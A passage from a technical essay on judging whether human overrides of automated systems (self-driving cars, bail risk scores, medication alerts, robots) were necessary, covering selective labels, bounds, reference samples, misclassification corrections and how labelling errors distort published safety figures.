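The outcome can't influence reviewers who judge before it occurs. In Bauer and colleagues' study, pharmacists assessed alerts within three days of a patient's admission, while they could still act on them. A robotics company could similarly send a reviewer data from the last few seconds before a takeover while the operator is still in control, although this requires staff and leaves no time for a replay.

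Blinding can deprive the panel of useful evidence about whether an override was necessary, such as what a pedestrian did after the takeover. The staged procedure therefore withholds the rest of the record only until members have voted on whether the override was justified.

A company can measure how much blinding changes its own labels by randomly giving half the reviewers the cut record and half the full one. If full records reduce the share of overrides judged justified from 60 to 30 percent, about 40 ratings per group are usually enough to detect the difference. Detecting a drop from 50 to 40 percent takes nearly 400 per group, and more if the same few reviewers supply all the ratings.

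## Tracking outcomes after overrides

Tracking what happens after an override can expose a harmful one. The motorcyclist's injury in Mountain View, for example, was clear without a simulation or a panel. But tracking measures only $H_h$, the harm that follows when the human steps in, so it can't show by itself that the override was necessary.

### When the system's choice can still be scored

Suppose a weather model predicts 20 millimeters of rain and a forecaster changes the figure to 5. The override has no effect on the rain, so the next day anyone can check both numbers against the gauge. But when a driver overrides a self-driving car by swerving, the swerve prevents the event that would have tested the software.

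Sometimes the direction of the override determines whether reviewers can find out who was right. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer refused someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

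Bail decisions have the same asymmetry. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score's recommendation in a random half of cases. The score recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where it was shown. In 162 of those, the judge chose a signature bond although the score recommended cash bail, and court records later showed whether the person missed a hearing or was arrested again. In the other 70, the judge set cash bail although the score recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond.

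Researchers can therefore score about 70 percent of these overrides, all of them lenient. The scores measure how often the judge was too lenient when overriding, but not how often the judge was too strict.

### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. It arises when people's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample of all cases. A "label" here is the recorded outcome, not a reviewer's verdict.

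Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases. People override it in 100 of them, and 2 of those end in harm. Of the 900 cases they leave alone, 36 end in harm. The rates are 2 and 4 percent, so the overrides appear to have halved the risk of harm.

That conclusion assumes that the 100 cases would have gone like the other 900 if nobody had stepped in. If people stepped in mainly when things looked bad, perhaps 20 of the 100 would have ended in harm without the overrides, which therefore prevented 18 harms. If they stepped in mainly because they were nervous about easy cases, perhaps only one would have ended in harm, and the overrides added one. If we assume nothing about what would have happened, the 100 cases could have produced anywhere from 0 to 100 harms without the overrides, so the net effect of the overrides lies somewhere between causing 2 harms and preventing 98.

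A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range for the overridden cases. With a million cases in the same proportions, it would still be 0 to 100 percent.

### Matching, random assignment and bounds

One way to narrow the range is *matching*, which means comparing overridden cases with similar cases that people left alone. Suppose that 80 of the 100 overrides happened in rain, and that the 900 other cases divide like this:

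| | Overridden cases | Other cases | Harms in other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 80 | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Dry | 20 | 800 | 16 (2%) |

If each of the 100 overridden cases had carried the same risk as other cases in the same weather, they would have produced $80 \times 0.20 + 20 \times 0.02 = 16.4$ harms without the overrides. On that assumption, the overrides prevented about 14 harms, while the raw comparison gives only 2.

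Matching assumes that the records contain everything that affected both the decision to override and the risk. A driver may have taken over because a cyclist glanced over their shoulder, which the logs don't record. In that case, the overridden rainy drives were more dangerous than the other rainy drives, and 16.4 is too low. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded differences makes evaluations misleading.

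Matching also assumes that each kind of case includes some in which nobody stepped in. If drivers always take over near an ambulance, there are no ambulance cases to compare with. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this second assumption is rarely reasonable either, because people tend to treat all the clearest cases the same way. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs both assumptions to derive exact answers, but it offers ranges for some measures when the human sees more than the record contains.

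Random assignment of cases gives every supervisor the same mix on average, even in characteristics nobody recorded. Suppose two supervisors each receive 10,000 cases at random. The first overrides 500 and has 400 harms in total, and the second overrides 2,000 and has 300. The second supervisor made 1,500 more overrides and had 100 fewer harms, which is one fewer harm for every 15 extra overrides. If that rate holds down to zero overrides, the system alone would have caused about 433 harms per 10,000 cases.

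This method requires that the supervisors affect the outcome only through their overrides, and that the trend continues beyond the data. The second supervisor may also be better at choosing when to step in, which would explain part of the difference. The method gives an average, so it can't show which of the 2,000 overrides were necessary.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used the random assignment of parole officers to study overrides of the supervision level recommended by a risk score. Overrides toward stricter supervision consistently reduced reoffending. But stricter supervision might have helped other parolees just as much, so the result doesn't show that the officers picked the right people.

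Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between decision-makers in another way, which they call *contraction*. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants. The algorithm then "detains" the ten of those 90 it ranks as riskiest, and researchers compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the 80 whom a stricter judge released from a similar hundred. They never have to guess a missing outcome, because the outcomes of everyone released are known. But the comparison leaves out the ten people the lenient judge detained, even if the algorithm would have released some of them.

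Where none of this is possible, analysts can publish *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and their stated assumptions. In the first example, they might assume that the overridden cases were between one and five times as dangerous as the rest, which had a harm rate of 4 percent. Without the overrides, the 100 cases would then have produced 4 to 20 harms, so the overrides prevented 2 to 18. A reader who thinks five times is too low can use a higher number.

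Bounds can be useful even without such assumptions if people seldom override in the direction that hides the outcome. D’Amour shows that when one compares the error rates of a human and an algorithm, and both kinds of error count equally, the range between the bounds is

$$2 \times \Pr(\text{human strict, algorithm lenient}).$$

The range is twice the share of hidden outcomes because, in each such case, either the human was right and the algorithm wrong or the reverse. In Dane County, 70 of the 948 cases had hidden outcomes, so the range is about 15 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow it further by also using cases where the judge didn't see the score.

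### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of this kind. It covers 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, and one of 62 judges decided. The judges worked rotating shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time were assigned to judges almost at random. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

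The researchers counted it as misconduct if a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested for a new crime before the case ended. To compare a judge with the algorithm, they needed to know how defendants whom the judge had detained would have behaved. They estimated this in three steps:

1. Take all defendants with a risk score below some cut-off. For each judge, plot the share of them released against the misconduct rate among those released. Draw a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. This estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone free.
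2. Repeat this for other cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge doesn't look worse just for being lenient.

After an adjustment for chance variation, an estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points). On average, the misconduct rate under the judges' decisions was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm's. The remaining 10 percent did better, so a person with discretion can improve on this algorithm. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too.

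An estimated 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14.1 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 97 percent.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 percent to 14.7 percent. But more defendants would have committed misconduct in total. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with almost 15 in 100 if all had been released.

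The results depend heavily on the extended line. With no assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But the researchers didn't have to extend the line far, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. When they extended it only to the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse, which makes the main finding fairly convincing for this city.

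This finding applies to judges' decisions as a whole and does not show whether any single override was correct. Even with this many cases, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to measure their performance reliably.

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Replacing the judge with the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, and showing the judge the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. These are interim results from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the score and court were different. Angelova and colleagues also held the release rate fixed, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the score's recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still lead to more mistakes because its cut-off is too strict.

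### Aims that the score leaves out

A judge may release someone against the algorithm's advice for a reason unrelated to risk, such as the defendant's job or family. If the defendant then misses a court date, counting the release as an error assumes the judge underestimated the risk, when the judge may have knowingly accepted it for the sake of another aim.

Angelova and colleagues reply that in this city the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also tested whether other aims could explain the judges' poor results. If judges cared mostly about serious crimes, they should do better when only violent offenses count, but the results were similar. When the researchers weighted each offense by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so a concern for racial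 fairness doesn't explain the poor results. Within groups defined by race, age, education or the severity of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These checks cover only aims that the researchers could measure. Judges who wanted to keep parents with their children, for example, could still appear to have misjudged risk when their fault was departing from their legal mandate.

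The objection is stronger for sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims at once. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed from a sentencing algorithm's recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. The working-paper version reports that judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. Many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy, so a later offense by one of these defendants doesn't show that the lenient sentence was a mistake.

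Some influences on judges are harder to defend. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the election, with little change in misconduct. In the larger study, judges released unrelated defendants at a rate 5.4 percentage points lower in the four shifts after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime.

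Supervisors who hear only about recorded failures may become too strict, even if every report is accurate. A bad outcome after a lenient decision is visible, but an unnecessary detention leaves nothing to report.

### Drug reactions after dismissed alerts

A doctor who dismisses a medication alert often goes on to give the drug, so the harm that the alert warned about can still occur. In the later intensive-care study, whose reviewers judged from patients' charts whether each override was appropriate, staff gave the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Reviewers then found 56 adverse drug events, or 3.4 per 100. Poly and colleagues report the rates by type of alert:

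| Type of alert | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |

The study's headline figures, 2.74 and 16.5 events per 100, are unweighted averages of these columns. The few alerts about older patients count as much as the many interaction alerts, so the averages aren't the rates for a typical override.

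After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were 6.14 times as high after an inappropriate override, with a reported 95 percent confidence interval of 4.63 to 7.71. That interval is too narrow for 56 events, because even if they had been split evenly between the two groups, it would run from about 3.6 to 10.4. The association is still clear, and the four other studies that Poly and colleagues found on this question showed an association in the same direction.

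This is good evidence that the reviewers' verdicts were related to real danger. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the doctors had followed the alerts. A patient who doesn't get the drug may suffer from the untreated illness, or react to the substitute. The reviewers also judged that 52 of the 56 events were only possibly caused by the drug, since an intensive care patient's confusion, for example, may come from the illness. In 36 cases the event was a lengthened interval on a heart tracing, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but isn't an injury the patient would notice.

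The number of events found also depends on how researchers look for them. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) reports 7 adverse drug events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, far fewer per override than in the later study. The hospital's software had changed between the studies, but a gap this large probably also reflects how closely the researchers followed each patient and what they counted as an event. Both approaches can miss late effects. The later study stopped at discharge, and the muscle damage that some cholesterol drugs cause usually takes longer than a stay in intensive care to appear.

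### Rare harms and near misses on the road

A car company could assign safety drivers to shifts at random and compare their records, as Angelova and colleagues compared the records of judges. But drivers would be harder to compare because contacts are rare. Waymo's cars around Phoenix had 20 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 3.3 per million, whereas about 16 percent of released defendants committed misconduct.

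Suppose one group of drivers has that rate and another has half of it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group must drive about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (3.3 + 1.65)}{(3.3 - 1.65)^2} \approx 14 \text{ million miles}.$$

Both groups together would need more than 28 million miles, which is about three years of driving by all the test fleets in California at their latest reported rate. The software would change many times over those years. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, roughly as rare as a fatal crash on American roads, each group would need almost 5 billion miles.

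Delayed effects lengthen the wait to learn an override's outcome. Neck pain may appear the day after a sharp stop, and mechanics may find a damaged wheel only at the next inspection. A takeover can also leave the car in the wrong lane and lead to a traffic conflict a mile later.

Near-collisions provide data much faster than collisions do. The SHRP2 recordings contain fifteen near-collisions for every collision, so counting both would give sixteen times as many events. If near-collisions also differed by half between the two groups, each group would need less than a million miles. A company could then compare drivers within months, or quickly notice that takeovers at a certain junction often force the car behind to brake hard.

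Near misses can stand in for collisions only if the two rise and fall together, and overrides can break that link. Drivers who brake at the slightest doubt might have fewer collisions with cars pulling out of driveways but more near misses with the cars behind them. Counting only near misses would make these drivers look dangerous even if they prevented more harm than they caused. The company would need to check the link separately for each type of conflict, which still requires data on actual collisions.

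Near misses after a takeover don't show what would have happened if the software had kept control, because they result from the human's driving. Reviewers can calculate the time-to-collision at the moment of takeover, and a very short one suggests real danger. But the usual calculation assumes that both vehicles would have kept their speed and direction, so it doesn't show whether the software was about to brake.

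## Measuring the errors in the labels

Replay, rollouts, panels and outcome tracking all mislabel some overrides. To find out how often a method does so, reviewers can relabel a subset of the overrides, called a *reference sample*, using the best method available and compare the two sets of labels.

Suppose a company has 1,000 overrides and its replay flags 60 of them as necessary. The company should be able to use the reference sample to measure the replay's sensitivity (the share of necessary overrides it flags) and specificity (the share of unnecessary ones it doesn't flag).

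### Sampling flagged and unflagged overrides

Reviewers can't calculate the sensitivity if they check only the 60 overrides flagged because of simulated collisions. Those checks would show how many of the 60 were false alarms, but they wouldn't find any necessary overrides among the other 940. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, observes that medical researchers similarly usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who tested positive.

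*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a language model checked a batch of conversations by AI agents that handle transactions and flagged none of them. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in that batch, all of which they would have missed if they had read only flagged conversations.

For the 1,000 overrides, reviewers could check all 60 flagged ones and a random 200 of the other 940. Suppose 31 of the 60 and 2 of the 200 turn out to have been necessary. Each of the 200 represents 4.7 unflagged overrides, so those 2 represent about 9. That makes about 40 necessary overrides in total, of which the replay flagged 31, so its sensitivity is about 0.77. The other 29 flagged overrides were false alarms, out of about 960 unnecessary overrides, so its specificity is about 0.97. Without this weighting, the reviewers would get a sensitivity of 0.94 (31 of 33) and a specificity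 of 0.87 (198 of 227).

The sensitivity is still uncertain because it depends on only two unflagged cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for 2 in 200 is about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, or 1 to 34 of the 940 overrides, so the sensitivity could be from 0.48 to 0.97. Reviewers can narrow this range by checking more of the unflagged overrides in which the simulated car barely avoided contact, since missed cases are more likely there. They then need to weight that group separately.

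### What can serve as the reference

The reference labels may be wrong too, because reviewers usually have to infer them.

One option is to accept a label when several methods agree on it. *SimFusion* (2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in a simple simulator and a more detailed one. It sorted them into those that passed in both, those that failed in both, and two kinds of disagreement, and it treated the detailed simulator's results as correct. But two simulators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption, for instance about how quickly other drivers brake. Keeping only the cases where methods agree also removes the close calls, such as the braking example with its margin of 1.9 meters, which makes the replay seem more accurate than it is.

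A blinded panel can provide a more independent reference if its members vote before seeing the replay or its label. But when necessary overrides are rare, a few panel errors can badly distort the result. Suppose 39 of the 1,000 overrides were necessary and the replay flagged 31 of them, a sensitivity of 0.80. The panel recognizes all 39 but also mislabels 2 percent of the unnecessary overrides as necessary, which adds 19. The replay flagged perhaps one of those 19, so it appears to have caught 32 of 58, a sensitivity of 0.55. If the panel and the replay make the same mistakes, such as missing the cyclists hidden by the parked van, the replay's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

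A trained value function is cheaper than a panel but harder to interpret. *Q-OIL* used one as its reference for scoring human corrections. People and the trained policy sometimes solved a task differently, for example by grasping an object from the left or from the right. A low score may therefore mean only that the person had a different plan.

### Withholding the override

Where failure is harmless, testers can let the system carry on and see what happens. *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022), by the American motoring association AAA, describes such tests on a closed course in California. Three cars with systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision approached soft dummies on moving platforms. A sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver didn't brake.

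The cars never hit a slower car ahead in 15 runs, or a cyclist riding ahead in another 15. They hit a cyclist crossing their path in 5 of 15 runs, and an oncoming car in their lane in all 15. One of the three cars slowed considerably before each collision with the oncoming car, while the other two didn't react.

For these cars, an override in the oncoming-car scenario would have been necessary. An override for the slower car ahead would probably have been unnecessary, but 15 runs aren't many. If each run had an 18 percent chance of a collision, there would still be no collisions in 15 runs about one time in twenty.

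To build a reference sample this way, a company would recreate some flagged and some unflagged overrides on a track, repeat each several times, and compare the results with the replay's labels. A track test uses the car's real brakes and sensors instead of the simulator's assumptions about them, but the results apply only to a dummy on a road like the test road (AAA's was straight, flat and dry). The test also doesn't show how other people would have reacted. In a reconstruction of the Mountain View crash, for example, someone would still have to program the car on the left to continue into the Waymo's lane or to give way.

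Track tests also can't include every kind of override, because testers can only recreate events in which it is safe to let the system fail. A replay that is accurate for dummies at moderate speeds may be less accurate for a truck at highway speed. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), United Nations guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared.

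Robot laboratories can withhold real overrides at random. Suppose a robot is washing plastic cups, and each time the operator presses the takeover button, the computer has a 50 percent chance of ignoring it. After 200 presses, the robot has carried on alone about 100 times. If it dropped the cup in 30 of those, about 30 percent of the overrides were necessary, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 22 to 40 percent. Reviewers can compare the replay's labels for those 100 presses with what the robot did. If cups fell in 10 of the 100 cases where the operator did take over, the overrides were also beneficial on average.

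This is about the best reference available, but it has weaknesses. Operators who notice that the button sometimes fails may press it earlier or stop paying attention, and people may supervise plastic cups less carefully than glass ones. And if the policy is somewhat random, a single continuation shows only one of the possible outcomes.

In simulation, researchers can withhold any override without risk, but they must check that the restored run matches the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored 3,000 saved points in their robot simulations, and the arm repeated its recorded movements exactly each time. A stricter test with a known answer still revealed a mismatch in what the policy observed in tasks with sensor noise. They corrected the error and reran the affected episodes to get new labels. A reference sample should therefore include some cases with known answers, such as stretches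 where nobody intervened.

### Correcting the count

The flagged overrides consist of necessary ones that the replay caught and unnecessary ones that it flagged by mistake:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share}).$$

Solving for the true share of necessary overrides gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

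Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

With 60 of 1,000 overrides flagged, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the true share is

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.77} \approx 0.039,$$

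or about 39 overrides. The replay caught about 31 of these and missed 8. The other 29 flagged overrides were unnecessary, so only about half of the flagged ones were necessary. The correction changes the total but can't tell reviewers which half.

Small changes in specificity have a large effect:

| Specificity | Estimated necessary overrides | Share of the 60 flagged that were necessary |
|---|---|---|
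| 0.99 | 63 | 84% |
| 0.97 | 39 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 13 | 18% |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0% |

If the specificity is below 0.94, the estimate is negative, so the assumed error rates don't fit these 1,000 overrides. Sensitivity matters less here. With the specificity at 0.97, raising the sensitivity from 0.60 to 1.00 lowers the estimate only from 53 to 31.

Reviewers have to estimate the specificity from a limited number of cases. Suppose the replay left 194 of a separate set of 200 unnecessary overrides unflagged, which gives a specificity of 0.97. The usual 95 percent interval for the specificity is then 0.946 to 0.994, and the estimated number of necessary overrides ranges from about 8 to about 68. The lower end of this range is too high, because the interval relies on a normal approximation that works badly for proportions close to one. An exact interval gives a range of zero to 62. *Comparison of Bayesian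 and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed, which uses a normal approximation, performs poorly.

Checking all 60 flagged overrides and 200 unflagged ones gives a better estimate for a similar amount of work. It counts the false alarms directly, so only the number of missed cases is uncertain, and the total lies between about 32 and 65. This assumes the reference labels are right.

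*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction reduced this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7 percent, and if two had, it would have been negative.

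When necessary overrides are rare, reviewers should measure specificity on many unnecessary ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers language models that grade other models' answers. It proposes a way to divide the reference sample between right and wrong answers to make the final confidence interval as short as possible.

Analysts can also apply the correction only where the event is more common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. It corrected the count within a group of reports where the apparent rate was about a thousand times higher than in the whole collection, because uncertainty about specificity would otherwise have dominated the result. A car company could do the same for takeovers in which another vehicle came within two meters of the simulated car. It would still need to sample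 the remaining takeovers to estimate how many were necessary.

### Combining many cheap labels with a few good ones

*Prediction-powered inference* estimates the true share without using sensitivity or specificity. As *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) explains, the method uses a small set of good labels to measure how far a large set of cheap ones is off. For overrides, the estimate is

$$\text{flagged share of all} + (\text{necessary share of sample} - \text{flagged share of sample}).$$

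The part in brackets is the *rectifier*. Suppose a panel labels a random 200 of the 1,000 overrides and finds 9 necessary, or 4.5 percent. The replay had flagged 14 of the same 200, or 7 percent, so the rectifier is −2.5 points. Adding it to the 6 percent that the replay flagged overall gives 3.5 percent, or 35 necessary overrides. The panel's labels alone would give 45, which is probably too high because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged overrides than the full set.

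If the replay makes many errors, giving its labels full weight adds noise to the estimate. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version of the method in which the analyst estimates a weight for these labels from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For a replay with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the best weight in this example is about 0.5. The estimate is then $4.5 - 0.5 \times (7 - 6) = 4.0$ percent, or 40 overrides.

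The benefit depends on how closely the cheap labels follow the good ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive a formula for a closely related method. With $n$ good labels, $k$ further cases that have only cheap labels, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two kinds, the variance of the estimate is

$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

times what it would be with the good labels alone. In the example, $n$ is 200, $k$ is 800 and $\rho$ is about 0.63, so the factor is about 0.68. The 200 panel labels are then worth about 290. That is a useful saving, but it doesn't come close to making 1,000 replays worth 1,000 panel reviews. With a weight of 1, the saving would almost disappear.

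Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found similar savings with a real robot arm. To measure how well a policy picks up and places objects, they paired 60 real trials with simulated ones and added hundreds of further simulations. For one policy, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.72, and the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20 percent. When they tested the second policy from a narrower set of starting positions, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations saved no real trials.

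To get even these correlations, the researchers used the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. A company planning a reference sample could estimate the correlation from a small pilot and use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to work out how many good labels it needs. If it treated its replay labels as good ones in that calculation, it would collect too few good labels.

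Both methods of combining labels require a reference sample that is random, or weighted to make up for not being random.

### When methods disagree

If the replay shows a collision but the panel labels the override unnecessary, reviewers should first look for an assumption that differs between the two. The panel may have counted only injuries as harm while the replay was set to count any contact, or the replay may have used a newer software version. These are mistakes in applying the labeling rule, and reviewers can fix them by rerunning the replay or the vote.

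Other disagreements depend on something unknown, such as the reaction time of the driver behind. In the braking example, the verdict changes at a reaction time of about 1.6 seconds. If a rear camera shows that driver looking down at a phone, a slow reaction is more likely, and reviewers can raise the probability of contact above 0.2. If the recording shows nothing useful, they should leave the probability unchanged or enter "undetermined".

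A majority vote between methods would hide the uncertainty and could easily give the wrong answer. For example, a replay, rollouts from the same simulator and a panel that has watched the replay might all indicate that an override was unnecessary, while a track test ends in a collision. The majority label would be "unnecessary", but all three results behind it may depend on the same overestimate of the car's braking. The track test measured the braking directly.

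If two methods make their errors independently, reviewers can combine their labels into a probability that an override was necessary. About 52 percent of the overrides that the replay flagged were necessary. Suppose a panel that hasn't seen the replay has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The probability for a flagged override rises to about 88 percent if the panel labels it necessary and falls to about 27 percent if the panel labels it unnecessary. If the panel had instead trusted the replay, its vote would add no information and the probability would stay at 52 percent.

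### When to repeat the audit

Error rates measured on one system can be badly wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a language model that graded two other models' answers to biology questions. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity, minus one, was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Fiedler found that applying the grader's error rates for one model to both can produce a confident but false result that the better model is worse.

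The same thing can happen with two releases of driving software. Suppose 39 of every 1,000 overrides were necessary with the old release and 30 are with the new one. The new release brakes more often, so the replay produces more false rear-end collisions and its specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.95. The replay now flags about 72 of every 1,000 overrides as necessary. If analysts correct that count with the old error rates, they get 55 and conclude that the new release is worse.

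Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saw a large shift of this kind in an automatic monitor for robots. They set it to raise false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, but on held-out tasks it raised them in 26.5 percent, so its specificity fell from 0.95 to about 0.74.

After changing the simulator, a company can rerun its old reference sample, because the correct labels for those overrides haven't changed. This takes little enough effort to do with every simulator update. After changing the driving software, the company needs new reference cases, because the old labels describe what the previous version would have done. Until it has them, it should publish the raw number of flagged overrides alongside any corrected figure, and state which software version the error rates came from.

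New operators can change the error rates even if the software and simulator stay the same. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices waited for clear signs of trouble, such as a stopped robot, while one experienced operator stepped in because the robot was navigating inefficiently. Suppose a replay has a specificity of 0.99 for takeovers from stopped robots and 0.93 for takeovers from moving ones. If 80 percent of the unnecessary takeovers involve stopped robots, its overall specificity is about 0.98. If a more experienced team's unnecessary takeovers are split evenly between the two types, it falls to 0.96. A company that measured specificity separately for each type can update the overall figure from the new mix, provided that the new operators' takeovers within each type are no harder to label than the previous operators' were.

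## How wrong labels distort reported safety figures

Companies usually publish necessary overrides as a rate, such as the average number of miles between them. Suppose the 1,000 overrides in the earlier example, of which 39 were necessary, happened during one million miles of testing. The true rate is one necessary override every 25,600 miles. But the replay flags 60 as necessary, so the company reports one every 16,700 miles, which makes its software look worse than it is.

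The errors also distort trends. On average, the replay flags 80 percent of the necessary overrides and 3 percent of the unnecessary ones.

Suppose better software reduces necessary overrides to 20, while drivers still take over 1,000 times. The flagged count falls 24 percent, from 60 to 45, although necessary overrides have fallen 49 percent. The replay still raises about 29 false alarms, because drivers make about as many unnecessary overrides as before.

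Suppose the software stays the same but more cautious drivers override it twice as often. If all the extra overrides are unnecessary, the flagged count rises from 60 to 90.

| What changes | Overrides | Necessary | Flagged | True miles per necessary override | Reported miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 39 | 60 | 25,600 | 16,700 |
| Better software | 1,000 | 20 | 45 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
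| More cautious drivers | 2,000 | 39 | 90 | 25,600 | 11,100 |
| Better software and more cautious drivers | 2,000 | 20 | 75 | 50,000 | 13,300 |
| Software that never needs an override | 1,000 | 0 | 30 | No necessary overrides | 33,300 |

If the software improves while drivers become more cautious, the reported rate gets worse. These figures are based on the assumption that the replay mislabels the extra overrides as often as the others. If the extra overrides happen in easy situations, such as waiting at a red light, the replay will probably raise fewer false alarms and distort the rate less.

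A company can also improve its reported figure by making the replay more accurate. Eliminating false alarms would cut the flagged count from 60 to 31, which looks much like halving the number of necessary overrides.

When California published the figures for 2018, Waymo announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, from 0.18 to 0.09 per 1,000 miles, and said this showed that its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. The cars probably were improving, but Waymo decided which takeovers safety had required, so a change in how it made those decisions could also have lowered the rate. Waymo also called disengagements in new territory "actually a good thing", because engineers learn from them. If driving in new territory can raise the rate, a fall could also come from more driving on familiar roads.

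### Dismissed and missed overrides

Wrong labels can also make software look safer than it is. Suppose the company rechecks the 60 flagged overrides and removes the 29 false alarms, but never looks at the other 940. It then reports 31 necessary overrides, or one every 32,000 miles, when the true figure is one every 25,600. Companies have an incentive to recheck only the flagged overrides, because clearing one improves the published rate, while finding a necessary override among the rest worsens it.

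If the replay produces no false alarms and its sensitivity stays the same, the reported trend is still correct. When necessary overrides fall from 39 to 20, the reported number falls by about the same proportion, from 31 to 16. But if engineers replace the model of other drivers with one that brakes sooner, the replay's sensitivity might drop from 0.80 to 0.40. The company would then report 16 necessary overrides instead of 31, even though the driving software hasn't changed.

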